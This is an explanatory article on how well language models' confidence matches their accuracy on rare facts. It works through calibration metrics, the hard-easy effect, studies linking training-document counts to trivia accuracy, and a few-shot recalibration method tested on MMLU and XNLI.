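# Calibration of pretrained language models on rare knowledge

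## How good average calibration can hide errors on rare facts

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and a chatbot builds its answers from those probabilities. Wrong answers do less harm when each answer comes with a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right. A model is calibrated if its estimates are reliable in this sense: about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level.

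The usual tests of calibration pool thousands of questions of different kinds. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a single average that covers both the capitals of US states and academic citations for theorems in functional analysis. A model can pass the pooled test and still be badly miscalibrated on questions about obscure people or thinly documented facts, or on questions in languages with little written text online. It could be too confident or not confident enough on these questions, and the pooled result would not show which.

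### Base models and post-trained models

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They first train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each training step adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human ratings to guide the training. The result is a post-trained model, as nearly every public chatbot is.

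A base model and the chatbot built from it can differ a good deal in calibration, so a result about the chatbot need not hold for the base model. Next-token training rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs, whereas human raters may simply prefer an assured tone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the calibration of token probabilities may get worse during post-training. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), cites studies in which heavy instruction tuning harmed calibration on rare facts in particular.

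### Three ways to read confidence

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Researchers obtain it in three ways, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) labels probability-based, consistency-based and verbalized.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence in an answer. The model assigns a probability to each token of the answer, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. On a multiple-choice question, researchers usually divide each option's probability by the total over all the options, so that the probabilities sum to one. But one answer can have many wordings, and the probability of a single wording can understate the model's confidence in the answer. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) shows a question whose correct option, "devoted",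 received a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" received 0.94.

Researchers can avoid some of this problem by asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and using the share of samples that agree as the confidence. But a model can produce the same wrong answer every time, and this method would then assign that answer high confidence.

Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes when asked for one. It requires no access to the model's internals, so it is the common choice for commercial chatbots. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that for RLHF-trained models, stated confidence can be better calibrated than the raw token probabilities, though it is sensitive to the prompt's wording.

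### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8, and compute the accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point per bin. A point on the diagonal means that accuracy equals confidence. The model is overconfident in bins whose points fall below the diagonal, where confidence exceeds accuracy, and underconfident in bins whose points fall above it.

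Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

If one bin has 600 answers with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.85, and another has 400 answers with confidence 0.50 and accuracy 0.60, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it does not show that the first bin is overconfident and the second underconfident.

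The Brier score takes the squared difference between confidence and correctness for each answer, then averages over all answers. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so at confidence 0.70 a right answer scores 0.09 and a wrong one 0.49. Lower is better, and the expected score is lowest when confidence equals the true chance of being right.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score because confidence can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

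A model has aggregate calibration when its confidence matches its accuracy at each confidence level over a whole set of questions. Conditional calibration is stricter because it requires the same match within a named group of questions, such as those about rare entities. Jiang and colleagues found that some earlier models lacked even aggregate calibration. The token probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2, including a version of T5 fine-tuned for question answering, were poorly calibrated on questions with set answers.

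### The long tail and its stand-ins

A few facts and entities appear often in training text, while the vast number that hardly appear at all make up the long tail. Badhe and colleagues describe the distribution as roughly a power law and include in the tail rare entities, niche expertise, low-resource languages and history with little presence online. They explain that a fact's expected effect on the network's parameters during training is proportional to how often the fact appears, so a rare fact produces few updates, and later updates from more common material can overwrite them.

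It is hard to measure directly how often a fact appears in the training text, because developers often keep the text private and a string search misses paraphrases. One workable measure is the relevant document count, the number of training documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. When the text is unavailable, researchers instead use the entity's popularity, measured by the number of Wikipedia links to its page, the page's views, or the number of language editions that cover it. These measures track public attention, which can differ from the content of the training text. Theoretical work also uses the monofact rate, the share of the facts sampled for training that appear exactly once.

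### A thousand answers at 70% confidence

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with confidence 0.70. Of these, 800 concern common entities and 200 concern rare ones.

| Questions | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common entities | 800 | 620 | 0.775 | −0.075 |
| Rare entities | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0 |

Suppose a model assigns 0.70 confidence to every answer, and exactly 70% of its answers are correct. All the answers fall in one bin, so the reliability diagram has a single point on the diagonal and aggregate ECE is zero. But on questions about rare entities, the model is wrong 60% of the time, while its confidence implies an error rate of 30%.

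A second model could give the same answers, but with confidence 0.775 on the common questions and 0.40 on the rare ones. Its aggregate ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.1875 against 0.21 for the original, and its AUROC 0.64 against 0.50. The Brier difference of 0.0225 is what statisticians call grouping loss, the added error from giving one confidence to answers whose chances of being right differ. The original model's fault therefore worsens both its Brier score and its AUROC. On real data, however, both also vary with question difficulty, so a mediocre value of either would not point to rare entities as the cause.

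In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in which every answer has a confidence of 0.8. Overall accuracy is also 0.8, but it is 0.65 on one group of questions and 0.95 on the other. They propose measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group before averaging. For the 1,000 answers above, this gives 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.12, while ordinary ECE is zero. Someone still has to choose the groups, and a bad choice will hide the problem just as pooling all the answers does.

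### Which way the error runs

The direction of the error follows from a line of algebra. Take all answers at one confidence level $c$. Let $r$ be the fraction of them that concern rare entities, $a_R$ the accuracy on those, and $a_C$ the accuracy on the rest. If the model is calibrated overall at this level, then

$$r\,a_R + (1-r)\,a_C = c,$$

and rearranging gives

$$c - a_R = (1-r)(a_C - a_R), \qquad a_C - c = r\,(a_C - a_R).$$

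The errors in both groups depend on $a_C - a_R$, the difference in accuracy between common and rare questions *at the same confidence*. If accuracy is lower on rare questions, the model must be overconfident on them and underconfident on common ones. In the example, the difference is 0.375, with 80% of it (0.3) appearing as overconfidence on rare questions and 20% (0.075) as underconfidence on common ones. As rare questions become a smaller part of the test, their overconfidence approaches the full difference and the error on common questions approaches zero. The problem is therefore worst for people who ask rare questions, and hardest for others to notice, when the test set contains few of them.

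A model can also be underconfident on rare facts and overconfident on common ones. This can happen if unfamiliar names lower its confidence by more than they lower its accuracy. The rare-fact answers that still reach 0.70 confidence are then unusually likely to be correct. If 90% of them and 65% of the common-fact answers at that level are correct, overall accuracy is again 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.70, even though the model is underconfident by 0.20 on the rare group and overconfident by 0.05 on the common group.

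Rare and other questions show no gap in accuracy at the same confidence if the model's confidence already reflects everything that rarity predicts about the chance of being right. The model then tends to be less confident on rare questions, and its answers to them at 0.70 confidence are right as often as any others at that level.

Low accuracy on rare facts is weak evidence of miscalibration. Accuracy on trivia questions falls as the number of relevant training documents falls, but a model that answers questions about rare facts with confidence 0.40 and gets 40% of them right is calibrated, while one that answers questions about famous facts with confidence 1.00 and gets 95% right is overconfident. A plot of accuracy against popularity can't show whether a model is calibrated unless it also shows confidence for the same answers.

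Many models, especially post-trained ones, are not calibrated overall. If a model is overconfident by an amount $b$ at level $c$, its overconfidence is $b + (1-r)(a_C - a_R)$ on rare facts and $b - r(a_C - a_R)$ on common facts, so it can be overconfident on both. Telling whether such a model's confidence fails to account for rarity therefore requires comparing its overconfidence on rare facts with its overconfidence on common ones.

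A correction that uses only the model's confidence cannot fix the problem in this example either. Temperature scaling, a standard method, uses one parameter to sharpen or flatten all of a model's probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve from old confidence to new. Either method would change 0.70 to the same new number for rare and common questions.

Overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others cancel out in real base models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested twelve such models on four benchmarks: two broad multiple-choice exams, a medical one and a set of human preferences between chatbot replies. They measured confidence as the model's own probability for its prediction. For each of the 48 pairings of model and benchmark, they learned a map that places questions close together when the model is miscalibrated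 on them in similar ways, then averaged correctness minus confidence over neighbouring questions. This picks out an overconfident region and an underconfident one, which they checked on questions held back from the fitting. In 18 pairings, the worse region's calibration error exceeded the error over all questions by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. Other pairings showed much the same overconfidence everywhere. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling reduced the error over all questions but often worsened calibration on questions where it had been good. The method did not use frequency, so it is unclear whether these regions are related to rare knowledge.

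### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect. In the standard experiment, a participant decides whether, for example, Finland or Zambia has the larger population, then gives a confidence between 50% and 100%. According to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets.

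The leading explanation is regression to the mean, in which estimates made from imperfect information fall closer to the average than the true values do. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) applies this to a person who has just taken a quiz and has only a rough sense of how she did. Her best estimate of her score is a weighted average of the score she expected beforehand and the score her rough sense suggests. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10 and gives that expectation a weight of one quarter. If she scored 9, she will guess 8 on average, and if she scored 1, she will guess 2. She underestimates her score on the easy quiz and overestimates it on the hard one, even though she is reasoning correctly by Bayes's law. The model in the 1,000-answer example could be in the same position. If nothing in its processing separates rare entities from common ones, the best it can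 do is give every answer a confidence of 0.70, and its error on rare entities comes from the missing information.

Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* shows that the hard-easy effect appears across a series of tests exactly when average confidence moves less than one-for-one with accuracy. This condition is easily met. Even a judge who is perfectly calibrated on every item will show the effect, because luck changes the number of right answers on a short test but not the judge's confidence. The judge therefore looks underconfident on tests that seem easy because of good luck, and overconfident on tests that seem hard because of bad luck. Juslin and colleagues reviewed experiments with two-choice questions and found that the effect nearly disappeared once they controlled for this artefact and for another that comes from the ends of the confidence scale.

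Grouping a language model's test questions by how many it got right builds the artefact into the result, because luck helps decide which group a question falls into. Training frequency and popularity are fixed before the model answers, so grouping by either avoids this problem. If there are enough rare questions to measure accuracy properly, a difference between rare and common questions is then much harder to dismiss as noise.

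Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven post-trained language models for the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. They used five existing tests and one of their own, and measured the confidence the models stated. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, accuracy averaged 94% and confidence only 82%. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school test, seven of the models got between 29% and 45% right, with average confidence between 64% and 90%. The same puzzles were easy for the other four models, which got more than 95% right. One of these, OpenAI's o3, was underconfident, with average confidence of 82%.

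Michael and colleagues' own test, LifeEval, avoids the artefact that Merkle describes. It asks for the age at which a person of a given sex and current age will die, and for the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the true probability, so luck does not affect the score. For the 1-year range, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, against a true probability of 9.6%. For the 20-year range, it averaged 80.5%, against 92.0%. Michael and colleagues also regressed overconfidence on difficulty for each model. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell in step with rising difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it did not change. The slope averaged 0.73 for the ordinary chat models, reaching 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, and 0.17 for the "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some of that advantage may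 come from memory, since three of the five reasoning models often reproduced specific values from the life tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did, and its slope was still only 0.18.

None of the six tests sorted questions by rarity, and the stated confidence of post-trained models differs considerably from the token probabilities of a base model. LifeEval questions also state the width of the range, which gives a model all the information it needs to lower its confidence, yet most of the chat models lowered it far too little. In a question about an obscure person, the only sign that a model should be less confident is the unfamiliar name.

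## Trivia questions and the number of training documents behind them

An unfamiliar name is a good reason for low confidence only if models do worse on things that their training text rarely mentions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues tested whether this happens in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). They worked mainly with base models whose training text is public, and for each trivia question they counted the documents from which a model could have learned the answer.

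### Counting the documents

The count depends on entity linking, in which a program finds the names in a text and matches each to an entry in a knowledge base, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Kandpal and colleagues ran a linker over five collections of text totaling 2.1 terabytes: the Pile, the English part of ROOTS, C4, OpenWebText and Wikipedia. The run took about three weeks on a 128-core machine and produced a list of the documents that mention each entity.

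They then linked the questions and answers of two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. If a question contained several entities, they used the one that shared the most documents with the answer. They dropped any question with a count of zero because they assumed the linker had made a mistake.

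A document can mention Dante and Florence without stating that he was born there. For each of 300 TriviaQA questions, the researchers read one relevant document chosen at random. A third of these documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information. If a question has a count of 10 relevant documents, only three or four of them may therefore state the fact.

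The main results cover two families of base models. The GPT-Neo models, trained on the Pile, have between 125 million and 20 billion parameters, and the BLOOM models, trained on ROOTS, have between 560 million and 176 billion. Each prompt contained four solved questions followed by the test question, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant training documents, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy also rose with the number of relevant documents for GPT-Neo, and for both model families on Natural Questions. Most TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so those with fewer have little effect on an average over the whole set.

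Kandpal and colleagues checked whether rare questions are simply harder by looking at how well people answered Natural Questions with the source text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Confusing questions are therefore unlikely to explain why models do worse on rare ones, though some answers may still be easier to guess than others.

### Taking the documents away

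To test whether the relationship was causal, the same team trained a base model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold band of document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model seldom got those right anyway.

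The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues reported accuracy only on questions whose documents they had deleted, so their results do not separate the effect of the missing documents from the model's general decline. A comparison with questions whose documents stayed in would have separated them. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain a large drop, so the missing documents were probably responsible. The experiment is much less informative about rare facts, because accuracy on them was already low.

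Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, repeated the counting with a stricter check. They used nanochat, a family of small models pretrained on 97 million public web documents. For each question they retrieved 100 candidate documents, kept those that contained the answer, and had another language model judge whether the surrounding passage answered the question. Models of about 2 billion parameters, some of them fine-tuned after pretraining, were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 confirmed documents as on questions with 1 to 5. The accuracy of models with 561 million parameters did not rise with the number of documents, but they got fewer than 2% of the questions right.

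Supplying the relevant text with the question removes most of the dependence on frequency. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose steeply and was highest on rare facts, as human accuracy was. Adding three Wikipedia paragraphs found by an ordinary keyword search also helped at every document count, and helped most on rare facts. Evidently, the models could understand questions about rare facts but lacked the facts themselves or a way to recall them.

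### The extrapolation and the models that came after

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts from memory alone. For Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size. The relationship was nearly linear ($R^2$ = 0.98). Extending the line to human accuracy gave more than $10^{18}$ parameters, although the paper's introduction gives $10^{15}$. They did not expect more data to help much either, because the five corpora largely covered the same facts, with rank correlations between their document counts ranging from 0.87 to 0.97.

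This estimate is now of historical interest. It extrapolated a line from about six models of one family by four to seven orders of magnitude, on the assumption that only model size would change.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) reached an even more pessimistic conclusion in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, 14,000 questions about entities whose popularity they measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo base models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and OpenAI's post-trained GPT-3 davinci-003 got 19%. Larger models did better mainly on popular entities, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that size helped a good deal on rare facts.

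Later results suggest how both could be right. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions grouped into seven tiers of obscurity. Among models of known size, overall accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Within a tier, however, accuracy stayed low until models reached a certain size, then rose quickly and leveled off. The rise began at larger sizes for more obscure tiers. A 20-billion-parameter model may still have been too small for accuracy to improve on PopQA's least popular questions.

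By 2026 the leading models, all post-trained, had improved a lot. On Li's sixth tier, GPT-5 got 44% right and GPT-5.5 got 67%. On the seventh, the best models got only 22% to 28%, and Li suspects that part of this is lucky guessing. A typical question at this level asks for the research area of a computer scientist with a few dozen citations, and for one of their papers or colleagues. The improvement came from larger models, since newer open-weight models did no better than older ones of the same size.

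Two features of Li's test make these numbers harder to use. Six reference models determined the tiers, and the seventh tier consists of questions that the strongest of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got wrong. The tiers therefore measure difficulty for models more than rarity in text, and sorting questions by past errors introduces the same selection artefact that affects tests of the hard-easy effect. An "I don't know" answer also scores no better than a wrong one. Claude Opus's overall score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mostly to the later version declining to answer more often.

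The gap between common and rare knowledge is also wide when models are asked for scholarly references. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, then scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a post-trained model with 1.6 trillion parameters, averaged 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32. From a curve fitted to smaller models, the researchers estimate that scoring 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. This comparison probably overstates the effect of frequency on any single fact, because ten correct references on rural dropout make up nearly a third of the literature, while a model can answer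 the climate change question with any ten famous papers.

A missing fact is only one possible cause of a wrong answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 post-trained models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and counted the fact as stored if the model supplied it in more than half of its gradable samples. They also asked about each fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions, and required the model to do well on all four questions.

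| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning first | 84.6% | 63.3% |

When the model reasoned before answering, recall rose by 20 points on the rare facts and 11 on the popular ones, so the gap narrowed but did not close. Reasoning may help a model work out a fact that it never stored, and the facts on even Wikipedia's little-read pages are well documented compared with those in Li's hardest questions. With those reservations, many of a leading model's errors on rare facts seem to be failures to recall information that is in the network. If so, its confidence may be a poor guide to what it has stored, because a small change in the question can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

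### What the measures of rarity leave out

The relevant document count is the closest measure of how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, but it requires public training text and a lot of computation. Kandpal and colleagues grouped counts in tenfold bands, so their lowest band does not isolate facts that appear exactly once, which the monofact rate measures.

Document counts can also overstate how often a model sees two names together, because developers cut long documents into fixed-length sequences for training, and the names may fall in different sequences. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared document counts with counts inside the actual training sequences of OLMo, a base model trained on a public corpus called Dolma. The two agreed closely, with document counts only slightly too high.

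Page views are much easier to obtain than counts of training documents. Mallen and colleagues chose them partly because they depend only on the entity in the question, so a system can look them up without having the answer. It can then search for supporting text only when the entity is obscure, which is useful because retrieval greatly improved answers about obscure entities but sometimes caused large models to make mistakes about popular ones.

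But facts about a popular entity can still be rare. A film star's page may have millions of views while the name of her first school appears on two websites. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the count of the question entity alone across the full set of questions, but not among those where the question and answer entities appeared together in fewer than five documents.

Page views are also a poor guide to differences among obscure entities. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared entities' Wikipedia popularity with how often they appear in the training text of two later OLMo models. Averaged over five types of entity, the rank correlation was 0.76 for all entities, 0.41 among popular ones and 0.10 among rarely mentioned ones. Correlations usually shrink when the range is narrow, but 0.10 is very low. A study that uses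 page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones, but it can't show much about how calibration changes from rare to very rare entities.

*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the entities in each domain into three bands by popularity, measured by votes or views where available and otherwise by the number of recorded facts. The head is the top entities that together account for a third of all popularity, the torso accounts for the next third, and the tail for the rest. For film and television, the head has 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail 7.5 million, so the tail mixes moderately known titles with ones that almost nobody has seen. The bands also differ between domains. GPT-4, a post-trained model, correctly answered 59% of questions about head entities for films but only 16% for academic research.

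None of these measures shows how easy an answer is to guess. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about an entity's country was high and did not rise with the entity's popularity, probably because names often reveal the country. Merullo and colleagues found that an OLMo base model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, even though star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. High confidence on such questions would be justified even when the fact is rare.

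### The same fact in two directions

A document count is the same whichever entity the question starts from, but a model's accuracy can differ. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) examined relations that hold both ways, such as marriage. They counted how often each name appears in Dolma, then paired people mentioned at least 100,000 times with people mentioned fewer than 1,000 times. They asked a post-trained OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters two yes-or-no questions about each fact, one with each name first.

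The model recognised 71% of 1,005 marriages when the famous spouse came first, and 45% when the obscure spouse came first. The gap was 9 points when the less famous spouse had between 10,000 and 100,000 mentions, and was not significant when both spouses had more than 100,000. Siblings showed a similar but smaller effect, while places that share a border showed little or no gap.

He and colleagues suggest that famous people usually come first in sentences about them, so a model is trained on more examples that go from the famous name to the obscure one. But all the facts in their test were true, so a model that was more likely to answer yes after a famous name would produce the same pattern. Calderon and colleagues found a related gap in open questions, where GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts in the direction of the original text and 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse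 direction was no harder for any of their models. Two questions about the same fact can call for different levels of confidence, which a single rarity score for the fact would hide.

### Accuracy without confidence

Together these studies are strong evidence that accuracy falls as facts become rarer, but they do not report the models' average confidence in the same answers. Confidence may also be higher for common facts, so the accuracy curves alone cannot show whether the models were calibrated.

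Head-to-Tail offers a rough clue about calibration, because Sun and colleagues told the models to answer "unsure" when they were not confident. The last column below is calculated from their figures. They list one model as Llama 2 (70B), which could refer to either the base or the chat version.

| Model | Entities | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or blank | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
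| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 54% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 35% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 14% |

GPT-4 said "unsure" far more often on tail entities than on head entities, and when it answered, it was only somewhat less accurate on the tail. Llama 2 said "unsure" about as often on both, and its accuracy when it answered fell by more than half on the tail. Only GPT-4 seems to have adjusted much for rarity. But "unsure" shows only that a model's confidence fell below some unknown threshold, so we cannot tell from these figures whether either model was calibrated.

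Merullo and colleagues came closer to measuring confidence in a base model. They tried to use OLMo's accuracy and the probability it gives the correct answer to predict how often a pair of entities appears in the training text. For types of fact left out of the fitting, the predictions were barely better than guessing the average frequency. This suggests that token probabilities do not track frequency in any simple way across different kinds of question. However, they used the probability of the correct answer, whereas calibration concerns the answer the model gives.

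The missing curve would be fairly easy to obtain for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their weights are public, and Kandpal and colleagues released their entity data, so a researcher could record the probability of each answer and plot it beside accuracy at every document count. Scoring would need care because exact matching marks some correct answers wrong, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) points out that sources on little-known facts often disagree, while most tests accept only one answer. Both problems would make a model look more overconfident than it is, and disagreement between sources could have the largest effect on the rarest facts.

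## A base model tested on 57 exam subjects

At least one study has measured confidence and accuracy on the same answers from a base model, though it grouped the questions by subject instead of by rarity. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) tested LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to virology. The model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability, and its confidence was that probability.

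On the exam as a whole, the model looked well calibrated. But when Li and colleagues computed ECE for each subject separately, most subjects had a higher ECE than the whole exam. To illustrate this, they pooled five subjects, which together had an ECE of 0.02. Each of the five had a higher ECE on its own, and the highest, for virology, was 250% higher, or about 0.07. They attribute this to overconfidence in some subjects canceling underconfidence in others when the subjects are pooled.

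A single subject can cover both common and rare knowledge. A virology exam, for example, can ask about influenza and about viruses that few people have heard of. Subjects also differ in difficulty and in how much calculation they require. The study can therefore show that calibration errors cancel between groups of questions, but not that rarity causes them.

### How much of the gap could be noise

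Even the evidence for cancellation needs checking, because small samples inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 24 questions with confidence 0.70. It should get about 17 right, but by chance it may get 14 or 20. ECE uses the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so getting too many right in one bin does not offset getting too few right in another. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that the estimate is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) adds that the inflation is worst for well-calibrated models, especially in small samples.

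The version of MMLU that Manggala and colleagues used has 13,869 questions, or about 243 per subject. Li and colleagues do not report their number of bins, but with ten equal bins an average subject would have about 24 answers in each. In a bin of $m$ answers with true accuracy $p$, the expected gap from luck alone is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

For a perfectly calibrated model with confidence spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, this gives an ECE of about 0.07 on an average subject, 0.11 on a subject with 100 questions, and 0.01 on the whole exam. Such a model would also have a higher ECE on most subjects than on the whole exam.

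For any fixed number of bins, this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so if five subjects are the same size, luck alone makes the typical subject's ECE about 2.2 times the pooled figure. Virology's was 3.5 times as high, but it was the worst of the five, and the worst of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Luck could therefore explain much of the gap between the subject and pooled figures in the five-subject illustration.

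Noise can also inflate ECE by different amounts in subjects with the same number of questions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives this inflation for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and finds that it falls as accuracy rises above 50%. A hard subject can therefore look worse calibrated than an easy one when it is not, and rare questions can look worse calibrated than common ones for the same reason.

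Li and colleagues acknowledge that MMLU's small samples can make the calibration curves jagged, but they write that a larger set, XNLI, confirms the finding. For each XNLI question, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The questions fall into 150 groups, one for each combination of ten genres and 15 languages. The model was Google's PaLM 2 Large, apparently also a base model, since they leave instruction-tuned models to future work. Its ECE averaged 0.059 over 2,000 random mixtures of the groups. Li and colleagues give no ECE for XNLI as a whole, so readers cannot tell whether the pooled figure was lower.

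Another of their results suggests that the groups' errors did not cancel much on XNLI. A single correction fitted to all the groups lowered the average ECE from 0.059 to 0.049, and their own method, which adapts to each mixture, lowered it to 0.045. The single correction would have helped much less if the groups had mostly erred in opposite directions. Still, each mixture can combine several genres and languages, which would hide some of the differences between them.

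A direct test would sort the MMLU questions into 57 random groups of the same sizes as the subjects. If the real subjects had clearly higher ECEs than the random groups, luck could not explain the difference. Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Correcting confidence from 20 questions

If subjects differ, no single correction can fix all of them. Li and colleagues designed a correction that adapts to each subject without needing any of its correct answers.

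They first built 20,000 random mixtures of subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history. For each mixture, they used the known answers to compute LLaMA-65B's precision curve, which gives the accuracy of all answers above each confidence threshold. A value of 0.8 at a threshold of 0.5 means 80% of the answers with confidence above 0.5 are correct. Unlike a reliability diagram, this curve does not depend on a choice of bins.

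They then trained a second, smaller model, LLaMA-7B, to predict the curve from 20 of the mixture's questions, without their answers. It predicts ten points on the curve, and straight lines connect them. Training penalized overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates, because overestimates lead people to trust answers they should not.

For a new mixture, the smaller model predicts the curve from 20 questions. Subtraction then gives the accuracy at each confidence level. Suppose 100 answers have confidence above 0.6, with a predicted precision of 0.70, and 60 of these have confidence above 0.7, with a predicted precision of 0.80. The prediction implies 70 correct answers above 0.6 and 48 above 0.7, so 22 of the 40 in between should be correct. The method changes the confidence of those 40 answers to 0.55 without changing the answers.

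The table shows the average ECE over 2,000 new mixtures.

| Correction | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM 2 Large, MMLU | PaLM 2 Large, XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.109 | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| One temperature for all groups | 0.099 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| One precision curve for all groups | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| Temperature fitted to 20 labelled questions | 0.120 | 0.079 | 0.094 |
| Curve predicted from 20 unlabelled questions | 0.074 | 0.053 | 0.045 |
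| True curve of each mixture | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

The predicted curve reduced LLaMA-65B's ECE by about a third and did better than no correction on 84% of the mixtures. A single temperature for the whole exam reduced ECE by less than a tenth. Fitting a temperature to 20 labelled questions made calibration worse, presumably because 20 answers are too few to estimate the temperature well.

These results are better evidence that subjects differ in calibration than the ECE of each subject, because the smaller model receives only the questions and has no information about which answers were right by chance. However, the test mixtures came from the same 57 subjects as the training mixtures. Li and colleagues kept the 20 sample questions out of training, but other questions may have appeared in both. If so, the smaller model could have learned which subjects had low scores by chance. On XNLI,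 they also held out ten groups entirely. The average ECE on those groups was 0.064 with no correction, 0.052 with one curve for all groups and 0.049 with the predicted curve, so adapting to the group helped very little.

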